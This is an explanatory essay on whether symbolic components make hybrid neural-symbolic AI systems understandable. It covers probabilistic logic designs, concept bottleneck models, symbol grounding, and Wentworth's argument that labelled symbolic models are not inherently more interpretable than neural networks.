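# Do Symbolic Components Make Hybrid Neural-Symbolic AI Systems Understandable?

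## What is a hybrid neural-symbolic system, and what is it to understand one?

A hybrid neural-symbolic system (also called "neuro-symbolic" or "NeSy") combines a neural network with an explicit symbolic component, and both contribute to the output. It draws on two long traditions in artificial intelligence. In symbolic AI, people write facts and rules in a formal language, and a program derives conclusions from them step by step. Neural networks learn from examples, through a training procedure that adjusts a large set of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the examples. Nobody can write down rules that pick out a pedestrian from raw pixels. A neural network can learn to do this, but its weights don't let anyone read off why it picked one out.

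Researchers disagree about how much symbolic machinery a system needs to count as a hybrid neural-symbolic system. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, set a fairly strict test. The system must contain symbols with defined operations, such as rules, a program or a database that accepts logical queries, and those operations must be used directly in training or in producing the answer. A chatbot that looks up documents before it answers fails the test. So does one that writes out its reasoning in ordinary prose, unless a program can execute or check it.

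### The two parts, and the formula that joins them

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) introduces the architecture with a simplified driving task. The neural front end, a neural network, takes a dashcam image and outputs a probability for each of a few named concepts, including "red light" and "pedestrian". These probabilities go to the inference layer, the symbolic part, which contains one rule: the car stops if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian.

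If the front end gave plain yes-or-no verdicts, the rule would settle the matter at once. It gives probabilities, so the inference layer has to combine uncertain concepts. Probabilistic hybrid systems do this by adding up every possibility that leads to the same label:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every combination of concepts c that entails the label y under the rules.

Here x is the image and y is the label, "stop" or "go". (The general version also divides by a constant, which equals 1 here because the rules allow exactly one label for each combination.) Suppose the front end gives a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian, and that the two are independent. Each can be present or absent, so there are four combinations.

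| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The first three rows sum to 0.92. It is quicker to subtract the probability of the one case in which the car may go from 1, which gives 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The calculation is easy with two concepts, but each added yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations, and twenty give more than a million. Practical systems therefore compile the rules into a compact diagram that gives the same sum with less computation.

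The formula also lets developers train the whole system on images paired only with the right action. P(stop | x) changes smoothly as the front end's probabilities change, so gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, can work backwards from an error in the label, through the rule, into the network. Developers usually train this way because labelling the objects in every image is expensive. If the right action was "stop" and the system gave it a probability of only 0.3, training will raise the probability of "red light", "pedestrian", or both. The training data doesn't specify which, and the concepts' names come from whoever wrote the rule.

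### The main designs

Designs differ in how they use the rules in training and in whether they still use them at run time. All the designs described here use the rules at run time except semantic loss and knowledge graphs that serve only to train a network.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known system of the probabilistic kind. It extends an existing language for logic programs whose facts carry probabilities, and lets a neural network supply some of those probabilities. Its standard demonstration is adding two handwritten digits. The programmer writes the rule for addition, and the network learns to recognise digits from pairs of images labelled only with their sum. At run time the system finds the facts that a query depends on, runs the network on the images to get those facts' probabilities, rewrites the relevant rules as a single logical formula and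 evaluates it. The network passes probabilities to the logic, and the logic passes gradients back during training, but neither has access to the other's internals.

*Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) introduced abductive learning, which runs the rules backwards during training. The front end guesses the concepts, and a reasoner checks whether they lead to the known answer. Suppose the right action is "stop" but the front end reports neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Three combinations would give "stop": a red light alone, a pedestrian alone, or both. The reasoner picks the one closest to the front end's own estimate, and the front end trains on it as the correct label. If the street actually has a pedestrian but the reasoner picks the red light alone, the front end learns from a false label. Later rounds of training can reinforce this error,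 according to *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025). At run time, the rules run forwards: the front end converts the image to concepts, and the rules derive the answer from them.

Semantic loss uses the rules only as a training penalty. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines the penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule, and adds it, with some weight, to the usual training error. If the right action is "stop", the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08, for concept probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and about 1.66 for probabilities of 0.1 and 0.1. In the version that Marconato and colleagues discuss, the network outputs the concepts and the action side by side. After training, the rule is no longer used, and the network produces the action directly. Training makes the output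 "red light, go" less likely, but nothing prevents it.

Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, an approach called fuzzy logic. Neural networks supply the degrees, and arithmetic replaces the logical words. In one common scheme "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, which for 0.9 and 0.2 gives 0.92 again, this time as a degree of truth. "For all" becomes a kind of average. In the version that *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) sets out, an exponent p controls how strict the average is. A rule that holds to degrees 1, 1 and 0.4 in three images scores 0.8 with p = 1 and about 0.65 with p = 2. Fuzzy arithmetic can give different results from the logic it replaces. "Red light or red light" means the same as "red light", but if "red light"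 has degree 0.9, the scheme above gives "red light or red light" degree 0.99. At run time a logic tensor network takes the most probable concepts and chooses the label that best satisfies the rules.

In other hybrids, a language model comes first. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) describes LEFT, a system in which a large language model turns a question about an image into a logical program and a separate engine executes it. Other systems pass the translation to a solver or a proof checker. The symbolic part does act at run time here, but the language model writes new input for it with each question. Mättas and colleagues point out that a well-formed program can still be the wrong one for the question.

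A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by named relations, such as a drug joined to a disease by the relation "treats". Some systems answer a question by running a logical query over the graph, and can return the facts they used. Others use the graph only during training, to shape a neural network's internal representations, and don't query the stored facts when they answer.

Engineers can also apply hand-written rules to the outputs of a trained perception network. The dashcam rule would work this way if the developers had first trained detectors for red lights and pedestrians on labelled objects. PyReason, a software library that Sinha and colleagues describe, applies logical rules to a network's outputs and can record the steps. Similarly, "shields" in robotics and game-playing systems block a network's action if it would break a safety rule.

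Finally, a system may learn a program. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe Fold-SE, which learns logical rules from a table of data, and NeSyFOLD, which learns rules over the filters of an image-recognition network. In both, the rules classify inputs at run time. Fold-SE can take the terms in its rules from the table's columns, but NeSyFOLD's filters have no names until the method assigns them after training.

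### Concept bottleneck models

A closely related kind of model has named concepts but no logic. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to a list of concepts that people specified in advance, and f computes the final prediction from those concepts alone. One of the paper's models graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

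This differs from the dashcam system in two ways. Every training example comes with the correct concepts as well as the correct answer, so the front end learns its concepts directly. Also, f is a learned function, whereas the hybrid uses rules. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes f as linear, a weighted sum of the concepts. Koh and colleagues used a linear layer for the birds but a small three-layer network for the knees, which is harder to interpret. Mättas and colleagues still list this work as an example of an understandable hybrid, and the debate over named concepts applies to both kinds of system.

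The restriction had little effect on accuracy in these two tasks. On x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than an unrestricted network (0.418 against 0.441, on a four-level scale). On bird photographs, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for the unrestricted network.

The design is attractive because a person can edit the concepts the model uses. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can change that one value and let f recompute the grade. The radiologist can also test whether a concept was a reason for the prediction, for example by setting "joint space too narrow" to "no" and seeing whether the model still predicts severe arthritis. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) states that the concepts should explain the prediction well because all information from input to output passes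 through them. Koh and colleagues add that if the model often gets the concepts wrong, editing them may not lead to meaningful results.

### Four senses of "understandable"

People who call a hybrid system understandable may mean quite different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton complained that machine-learning researchers often call their models interpretable without defining the term, and asked that every such claim specify a definition. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model after the fact and may not show how it works. For hybrid systems, four senses of "understandable" are worth distinguishing.

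**The inference can be traced.** A trace is the record of the symbols and rule applications that led to an output. For the dashcam image, it contains red light (0.9), pedestrian (0.2), the stop rule, and the output "stop" (0.92). Lipton's strictest form of transparency, simulatability, requires that a person can go through every calculation of the model in reasonable time. A person can do this for the stop rule but not for a rule base with thousands of entries, which is why Lipton denied that rule-based systems are inherently interpretable. An unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

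**Each symbol stands for what its name suggests.** This depends on grounding, the link between a symbol and the things in the world it is meant to stand for. Lipton's "decomposability" is a similar requirement that each part of a model, including each input, have an intuitive explanation. The inputs to the inference layer are the concepts. If the "red light" concept also responds to pedestrians, the trace is still complete and each step valid, but the label "red light" misleads the reader. The car may still stop whenever it should, because training on correct actions can leave concepts wrongly grounded, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits of hybrid systems, but hold that it depends on grounding.

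An explanation is **faithful** to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. Mättas and colleagues contrast this with plausibility, which is how right an explanation sounds to a human reader. Delvecchio and colleagues make a related distinction between methods whose rules constrain the output and methods that reconstruct a plausible line of reasoning afterwards. For example, a network trained with semantic loss might correctly output "red light" and "stop". The explanation "It stopped because the rule requires a stop at a red light" sounds right, but the rule played no part in producing that output, and the network may have reached "stop" some other way.

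An explanation can also be faithful without being grounded. In a system that applies the rule at run time, "it stopped because the red-light concept was active" can be an accurate report about the machine even when the street contains a pedestrian and no traffic light.

**People can use it to predict or correct the system.** The evidence for this has to come from people. An experiment can measure comprehensibility in this sense by having people study a rule or program and testing how well they apply it to new cases. It can also measure whether people make better decisions when they can inspect and override the concepts. The tests in Koh and colleagues' paper simulated those corrections by replacing wrong concept values with the true ones. They therefore measured how the model responds to a correct edit, but not whether a radiologist would notice the mistake. Lipton remarked that a person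 may feel more at ease with a model they understand even when the understanding serves no obvious purpose, so a user's report of satisfaction doesn't show that they can predict or correct the system.

Another of Lipton's notions, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training is transparent in this sense if one can prove that it will settle on a unique solution, or that it will work on a new problem. Lipton held that modern deep learning lacks this transparency. A hybrid system whose front end learns by gradient descent lacks it too, however clear its rules are.

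Relocated opacity is the claim that symbolic components move what people cannot understand to the step that supplies the symbols, rather than removing it. On this view, people can fully understand the stop rule, but how the network turned an array of pixels into "red light, 0.9" is as hard to understand as it would be in any other neural network.

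## What does the symbolic part let people see?

Advocates of hybrid systems can accept an opaque front end because their case rests on the symbolic reasoning that follows. That case goes back to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with explicit rules. One of them, the medical system MYCIN, could list the rules behind a diagnosis, as Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano recall in *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of symbolic methods for explaining deep learning. Popular explanation tools for neural networks highlight the pixels that most influenced an answer, but don't show any reasoning. Designers of hybrids want to recover the list of rules while keeping the network's ability to handle images and text. Michel--Delétie and Sarker, in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, argue that symbols are a good medium for explanations, so a system that already uses them to decide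 has a natural advantage.

### What people can do with an explicit inference layer

The most basic benefit of the symbolic part is that people can trace how the system gets from intermediate symbols to an output. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that people can examine these symbols, and that the program that processes them is a faithful explanation of the output. The explanation is faithful because the program computes the output. A tool that explains a trained network from outside has to approximate what the network does, and the approximation may be wrong.

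People can also use a rule that runs every time to predict something about the system's output on images it hasn't processed yet. Anyone who has read the stop rule knows that if the front end gives "red light" a probability of 1, the output cannot be "go". Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish enforcing a rule like this from encouraging it in training. A network trained with a penalty for breaking a rule may still break it if that improves other parts of the training objective, whereas an explicit layer can check each output against the rules and repair or reject it.

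The trace also narrows the search for a mistake. Suppose the car stops on an empty street with no traffic lights. If the trace contains "red light, 0.9", the fault is in the front end. If both concepts have probabilities near zero, the fault is in the rule or the code that runs it. An ordinary network would give the developer only the output "stop".

Finally, people can edit the rules. Suppose the front end also predicts "cyclist", a concept that the stop rule doesn't use. A developer who wants the car to stop for cyclists can add "or a cyclist" to the rule, without retraining the network or working out which of its weights to change. Marra and colleagues suggest that when people correct a concept, they could also use the correction to train the network not to repeat the error, though someone has to notice the error first.

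### The green cylinder

Stein and colleagues give a worked example of finding an error this way, using CLEVR, a collection of questions about images of simple objects. Their hybrid used Gemini, a large Google model that accepts images, with no extra training for the task. Gemini listed the objects and their properties, and a program worked out the answer from the list.

One question asked what a green cylinder of the same size as a yellow metallic cube was made of. The system answered "rubber", but the correct answer was metal. To answer such a question, a program has to find the yellow cube, look up its size, find the green cylinder of that size and return its material. The researchers checked the program's input symbols and found that Gemini had listed the green cylinder as rubber, which the program then returned as its answer.

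If Gemini had answered the question directly, the answer "rubber" could have come from picking the wrong object, misjudging a size or misreading the material. Gemini could have written out its reasoning in prose, but Stein and colleagues point out that such prose is not guaranteed to describe how the model reached its answer.

In another of their examples, the fault was in the program. The example comes from CLUTRR, a set of short texts about people, with questions about how two of them are related. Gemini extracted the right relations from the text, but the program couldn't deduce an answer from them, so better perception wouldn't have helped. In both cases, looking at the symbols was enough to tell which part had failed.

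The cylinder example is limited evidence. The researchers already knew the answer was wrong, so they knew to look for an error. It is also a single example, and doesn't measure whether people find errors faster with the symbols than without them. The trace shows where the mistake occurred, but not why. Stein and colleagues attributed it to the material being hard to identify, a judgement about the picture that nobody could have made from the word "rubber" alone.

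Scallop, a hybrid whose neural part Stein and colleagues trained on the task, got the same question right. They suspect that in cases like this the trained network had memorised quirks of the dataset. If so, the trace contains the correct symbol, "metal", because of those quirks, but it would look the same if the network had recognised the material properly.

### "Interpretable by design", on two conditions

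Marra and colleagues, who advocate hybrid methods, wrote their paper after a 2026 workshop on the subject. They say that hybrid models can typically count as "interpretable by design" if the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts.

Anyone can check the dashcam system's sum over three combinations by hand, but with twenty concepts, hundreds of thousands of combinations might contribute to one label. Every step would still be on record, but nobody could follow them all. Marra and colleagues warn that even the compiled diagrams that reduce the computation for such sums can grow exponentially. A developer might show users only the most probable combination, which for the dashcam image is "red light, no pedestrian" at 0.72. This is easier to read, but it leaves out the combinations that contribute the other 0.20 of the label's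 0.92 probability.

The condition about meaning applies to numbers as well as names. Marra and colleagues give the example of a network that receives 0.7 and 0.2 as the probabilities of two independent events. The probability that both occur is their product, 0.14. An ordinary network could learn to output 0.5 instead, which a reader would mistake for the probability that both occur because it is between 0 and 1.

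Marra and colleagues concede that even when both conditions hold, the trace is faithful only to the symbolic computation and doesn't explain how the neural part produced its symbols. To explain that, they point to methods that study the network itself, for instance by identifying the circuits that carry out a computation.

This is much of what critics mean by relocated opacity, but advocates can reply that relocating it helps. With an ordinary network, the unanswered question is why the car stopped, while with the hybrid it is why the front end gave "red light" a probability of 0.9. The second question is just as hard to answer from the weights, but a person can check the symbol by looking for a red light in the photograph, without knowing how the network arrived at it.

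This reply works only when people can judge whether a symbol applies. Stein and colleagues also tested a system that identifies plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. When they asked people to judge the texture from photographs, agreement was barely better than chance (0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These people can read a trace that contains "smooth" or "glossy", but they can't reliably check whether those words are correct.

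### Rules that act only in training

Michel--Delétie and Sarker, who are also sympathetic to the approach, warn that hybrid systems "are not always interpretable". They say the symbolic structures often need a strong enough role for the system to be interpretable, especially in the steps that lead to the final output. Systems that use rules only as a training penalty, such as those trained with semantic loss, don't give symbolic structures this role.

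Training mixes the rule's influence with that of the examples in the network's weights, so a developer can't inspect the rule separately or trace its application. This removes all the benefits described above. If the car stops on an empty street, the developer can't tell whether a rule or a concept was at fault, because the network may not have derived the action from its concepts. Adding "or a cyclist" to the rule has no effect until someone retrains the network.

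Marra and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the rules as an explicit component if people are to inspect the reasoning. Developers could also check the finished network's outputs against the rule. This would show whether each output obeys the rule, but not why the network produced it.

### Why compliance is not yet an explanation

A rule that forbids some outputs can explain why a system avoided them, but not why it chose one permitted output over another. The dashcam rule is unusual because it permits exactly one action for each combination of concepts, so showing that an action complies also shows how it follows from the concepts. Most rules permit more than one output, including those in safety layers that only block dangerous actions.

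*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) discusses a case from drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in a factory, such as a contaminated raw material, regulations require a fixed series of steps: record the problem, classify its severity, find the cause, and propose and approve a correction. In the proposed design, a formal model of the process determines which step comes next, and a language model does the work within each step. For the severity step, the language model must answer "minor", "major" or "critical", and "critical" triggers a mandatory report to the regulator. The symbolic layer checks that the answer is one of these three words and that any required report follows.

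Suppose the language model classifies a serious contamination as "minor". The answer is one of the permitted words, and "minor" doesn't require a report, so it passes both checks. The record shows that the classification happened at the right point in the process, but not why the model chose "minor" or whether it was right. Rombach and colleagues state that their design guarantees structural compliance but not the correctness of individual judgements. Stricter checks are hard to write. Rombach and colleagues say that formal methods alone cannot verify whether the proposed correction addresses the cause of the problem, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

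A network can even follow a rule perfectly when its symbols carry no information about the input. Marra and colleagues describe a network that receives images of three handwritten digits and is trained only to make its first two predicted digits add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule every time by labelling every image 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### How often do researchers test the claim?

Colelough and Regli reviewed 167 publications on hybrid systems from 2020 to 2024. According to Rombach and colleagues, only 28% of these covered explainability, compared with 63% for learning and inference, 44% for knowledge representation and 5% for metacognition (roughly, systems that monitor their own reasoning). These figures add up to 140%, so a publication can count towards more than one research theme. As cited, the 28% measures how many publications deal with explainability as a topic, so the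 share that tested whether an explanation was faithful or useful could be much smaller.

Michel--Delétie and Sarker selected 54 papers from more than 10,000 presented at leading conferences in 2021 and 2022. The selected papers made trustworthiness a central aim and gave symbolic knowledge an active part. All but two focused on interpretability. They found that the papers seldom assessed whether explanations matched the actual decision process, and that readers usually had to understand a method in depth to judge this. They cite five papers that included user studies. User studies are unlikely to be more common in the rest of the field, since the selection favoured researchers who cared about trustworthiness.

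Little seems to have changed since. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025, about 45% of them on hybrid designs. They report that researchers claim hybrids make reasoning more traceable, but that few studies include human participants and evaluation methods vary widely.

The survey by Mättas and colleagues allows a comparison with other claims about hybrids. The survey tags each claim by the support its paper gives. "Measured" means that the paper reports an experiment with a stated task, dataset and measure. "Formal" means that it offers something like a proof under stated assumptions. "Claimed" means that it asserts the benefit without either. Adding up the tags in the survey's tables gives these totals:

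| Claimed benefit | Measured | Formal | Claimed only | Not evaluated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 127 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 140 |
| Reliability | 54 | 29 | 8 | 0 | 91 |
| Understandability | 41 | 6 | 29 | 7 | 83 |

About 35% of the tags for understandability are for improvements that researchers claimed but didn't test, compared with 9% for reliability and 4% for performance. These are shares of tags, not papers, because one paper can receive several tags. An improvement can count as "measured" even if the experiment didn't involve people.

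Mättas and colleagues also suggest how to test it. Developers should first specify exactly which program, query or proof counts as the explanation, and what executes or checks it. They should then change an input or a concept and check whether the answer changes as the rules predict. For the dashcam system, this could mean setting "red light" to 0 and checking that the probability of "stop" falls from 0.92 to 0.2. If the system relies on stored facts, developers should remove a fact that it cites and check whether the answer fails. Finally, they should check whether the explanation helps people with at least one real task, such as finding errors. The first three steps need no human participants, so the cost of user studies can't explain why so many papers report no tests at all.

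### Symbols as checkpoints

Two proposals from 2026 accept that much of a system will remain opaque, and ask how symbols could still help people supervise it.

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, is concerned with language models that take actions, such as paying out money. An explanation that arrives after the payment is too late to stop it, so Yang wants models to produce checkpoints while they compute. A checkpoint is an intermediate result that people can understand without extra tools and that the rest of the computation depends on, so changing it changes what follows. In Yang's example, a customer-service system for refund requests has a checkpoint at the refund amount. A supervisor could correct the amount before the system acts on it, even without knowing how the network arrived at it.

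NLProlog, an existing hybrid that Yang cites, answers questions through a series of proof steps, and people can read the symbols in each step. Within a step, a neural network scores how similar two pieces of text are. A person can see that the proof treated two phrases as equivalent, and can object to that, but cannot see why the network scored them as similar.

Yang argues for several checkpoints because a single one, as in a concept bottleneck model, shows only one stage of a computation that may have many. But making every part of a large language model readable would restrict it too much. Such models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions (roughly, separate numbers in their internal state) by letting concepts overlap. If each dimension had to stand for one nameable concept, the model could represent far fewer.

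The proposal depends on symbols that cover everything the model might deal with, and Yang admits that nobody has such a vocabulary. Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s, shows how hard it is to build one by hand. Most existing hybrids have a small neural network and a narrow task. Yang also treats symbolic representations as understandable by construction. This assumes that people agree on what the symbols mean, which Marra and colleagues make a condition for understanding them.

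Rombach and colleagues propose that explanations label their guaranteed parts and best-effort parts separately, so that readers don't extend the certainty of one to the other. An auditor of the drug-factory system, for example, might ask why a step took place when it did, how the language model reached its judgement, and whether the output met the formal requirements. The auditor can answer the first question from the process model and the last from the record of checks, which both show what the symbolic layer did. For the second question, the auditor has only the language model's own account, which may not match its internal computation.

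In the dashcam trace, the step from 0.9 and 0.2 to "stop, 0.92" would be labelled "guaranteed", but the figures 0.9 and 0.2 and the names "red light" and "pedestrian" would not. Rombach and colleagues present this as a research agenda and say that their overall design has not yet been shown to be practical.

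## Does a symbol's name tell us what it means?

A person can read the dashcam trace because it contains the labels "red light" and "pedestrian". A programmer chose those labels, and the inference layer would compute the same result with any others. Critics who say that symbolic components only move the opacity elsewhere rely on this fact. Their argument began as a complaint about purely symbolic programs, long before today's hybrids.

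### McDermott's renaming test

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized his own field for sloppy thinking. According to Paine's (2009) blog post of the same name, he ridiculed three mistakes, all of which he admitted to making himself. One was the "wishful mnemonic", which Envisioning's glossary entry *wishful mnemonics* (2026) defines as giving part of a program a name like UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that the part does what the name suggests. A name like "G0034" would not suggest that the part does anything in particular.

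McDermott's examples included semantic networks, which store facts much as today's knowledge graphs do. In one, an "is a" link runs from HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The program contains only two strings of letters and a link, though they look like knowledge about happiness. McDermott advised programmers to use arbitrary, machine-generated names in key places and see whether they still admired the system. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, for example, the program records only that happiness is a G1073.

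Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* makes the test stricter by replacing every name. The fact becomes G1071(G1072, G1073), which could just as well be about hamburgers or apples. Yudkowsky argues that nobody could recover the deleted names from what remains.

The dashcam rule has the same problem. Renaming its symbols turns it into "G3 if and only if G1 or G2", and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 for G1 and G2 still give 0.92 for G3. The same rule could run a fire alarm that responds to smoke or heat.

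Unlike McDermott's semantic network, however, a hybrid has a front end that responds to images. Someone who receives the renamed system can run it on a few hundred photographs and note when G1 is high. If it is high for red traffic lights and low for everything else, they can restore the name "red light" without having seen the original label. If it is also high for brake lights, the original name was misleading. Either way, the evidence for what G1 means comes from the photographs rather than the name.

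### Harnad's grounded categories

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned this kind of complaint into a research question. He asked how a system's symbols could have meaning in themselves, without a person to interpret them. To illustrate the problem, he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every string of characters leads only to more strings. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes classical symbolic AI as stuck in the same position, with access only to symbols and how they follow one another.

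English labels don't give symbols meaning for the machine, because English words are symbols too. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of "chair". People can use the word in place of an actual chair because they have experienced chairs, but the text alone is as ungrounded as any other symbol.

Harnad's solution was to combine symbols with learned perception. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out the steps. A system first needs "iconic" representations, which preserve enough sensory detail for it to judge how similar two inputs are. It also needs "categorical" representations, which keep only the shared features that let it identify members of a category. Names for these categories form a basic set of grounded symbols, which the system can combine to build the rest. In Harnad's example, a system that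 can already recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise a zebra the first time it sees one. He proposed using neural networks to learn the categories.

Hybrid systems follow much the same plan. But Harnad asked whether a symbol means anything to the system, whereas a person reading a trace needs to know whether the symbol's name matches its meaning. A symbol named "red traffic light" that reliably responded to both red traffic lights and brake lights would have a stable connection to the world but a misleading name.

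A symbol also has to apply to cases that are new to the system. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses robots built on the ideas of Rodney Brooks, who wanted robots to respond to their surroundings without a central model of the world. It reports an objection by the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, who argued that such robots learn to recognise only individual things. At best they would learn something like a proper name, whereas "red light" is a predicate, a term that applies to any number of things. A front end that had memorised the traffic lights in its training images would have the same problem.

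*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) argues that several different problems share this name. It criticises experiments in which robots learn to communicate, because the programmers decide what counts as success and adjust the robots to achieve it, so the meaning still comes from outside the robots. This is a serious objection for anyone who wants to explain how a machine could understand language. Developers of hybrids, however, only want "red light" to mean what people mean by it, so they need a standard that people impose. The paper says that finding settings that link words to types of object is one of the problems that can be solved, though not by philosophers.

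### Wentworth's argument

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used the renaming test in 2022 to argue against the belief that symbolic models are easier to understand than neural networks. His post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, begins with a small causal network of the kind Judea Pearl uses. The season affects both rainfall and how often a sprinkler runs. Rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, which makes it slippery.

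The mathematics doesn't depend on any of these words. Wentworth points out that the same code could model how well he sleeps:

| Node | Arrows to | Sidewalk version | Sleep version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | season | season |
| B | D | sprinkler | room temperature |
| C | D | rain | exercise |
| D | E | wet sidewalk | sleep quality |
| E | none | slippery sidewalk | productivity the next day |

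With random strings for labels, the network has the same content but no longer looks easy to understand. Wentworth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The calculations in a logical or probabilistic model don't depend on its labels.
2. To interpret a model is to connect its internal parts to things in the world.
3. The labels can't make that connection, so a researcher has to ignore them and work out what each part means, just as with a neuron.
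4. Researchers are no better at checking that a node labelled "tree" reliably represents trees than at checking this for a neuron.

He concludes that deep learning systems are no less interpretable than the alternatives, and suggests that people may be lucky that deep learning is ahead. People may assume they know what a node called "sprinkler" means, an assumption nobody makes about an unlabelled neuron.

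### What structure can tell a reader

In a comment under Wentworth's post, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. Suppose a probabilistic program needs M unlabelled parameters for a task, and a neural network needs N. If M is 5 and N is 5,000, Byrnes wrote, the program is obviously easier to interpret. If M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion, people can understand neither. He proposed a different title, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can also be giant, inscrutable messes.

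The sprinkler network shows why a small structure helps. Suppose someone has the unlabelled diagram and an unordered list of the five names. There are 120 ways to match names to nodes (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Only A has no incoming arrows, so it must be the season. Only D has two incoming arrows, so it must be the wet sidewalk, and E must be the slipperiness that follows. Two possibilities remain, because the sprinkler and the rain have identical arrows. A year of data would distinguish them, since Wentworth's example has more rain in spring and more sprinkler use in summer.

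The structure eliminated 118 of the 120 possibilities, but only because the person already had the names. Without them, the diagram fits the sleep model just as well. The dashcam rule helps even less, because "a red light or a pedestrian" means the same in either order, so the rule can't show which concept is which. Researchers have since formally proved that rules and correct answers can fail to determine what each concept means.

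Large models can be hard to understand even when every name is accurate. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) discusses linear models, which add up weighted inputs. When inputs are strongly correlated, one may be useful only when another is missing, and one that should intuitively count in favour of a prediction can get a negative weight. According to the article, it isn't clear that linear models with thousands or millions of inputs are easier to interpret than deep networks.

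Alex Khripin, another commenter, imagined a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Khripin called this detector interpretable, though not robust. Wentworth disagreed, because anyone who interprets it as a tree detector is wrong. They were using "interpretable" differently, but the example counts against Wentworth's third premise, because the code's structure gives evidence about meaning that the label doesn't. Reading the code shows that "tree" is the wrong name and that "green area" would be a better one. This is possible because the code covers every step from the pixels to the output, which a hybrid's rules do not.

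Khripin also pointed out that labels in older systems usually come from a known measuring procedure. "Season" might come from a calendar, and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, so a person can check the name against the procedure. The dashcam front end has no such procedure for "red light", and its developers may not even have labelled examples.

### Human error and learned labels

One commenter asked whether human engineers ground the symbols themselves when they decide which boxes in a model represent which concepts. Wentworth replied that large programs written by people have the same problem. Variables often stop matching their names, and many ordinary bugs are of this kind. He conceded that the problem is much worse in machine-generated systems of the same size.

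A commenter named DragonGod argued that this refuted the title, because if the problem is worse in learned systems, then those systems are less interpretable. DragonGod added that a human programmer's mistake seems easier to fix than one from a completely opaque labelling process. A programmer who finds "sprinkler" connected to the wrong valve can trace the wiring and move one connection. In a neural network, there may be no single weight that connects a concept to the wrong thing.

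Wentworth answered that a fair comparison must be between systems that solve the same problems. People can't write a model by hand that does everything deep learning does, so logical and probabilistic models would also have to learn their structure. This is a strong argument against hoping to replace neural networks altogether. It matters less for hybrids whose rules people still write by hand, though the harder problem remains in the neural front end.

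Tan Zhi-Xuan, a researcher in probabilistic programming, offered large symbolic models that people already build and use as a different kind of counterexample. These include the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Each may be too complex for one person to understand fully, but Zhi-Xuan considers them far more interpretable than learned neural models. Their builders designed the parts and can improve them as their understanding grows.

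These simulators show that a model can be large and still well organized, but they are weaker evidence about grounding. In RenderMan, a light source is whatever the code treats as one, so the name can't be wrong in the way "red light" can be when a system gets its input from a camera. GLEAMviz is closer to the camera case because its categories have to match real patients.

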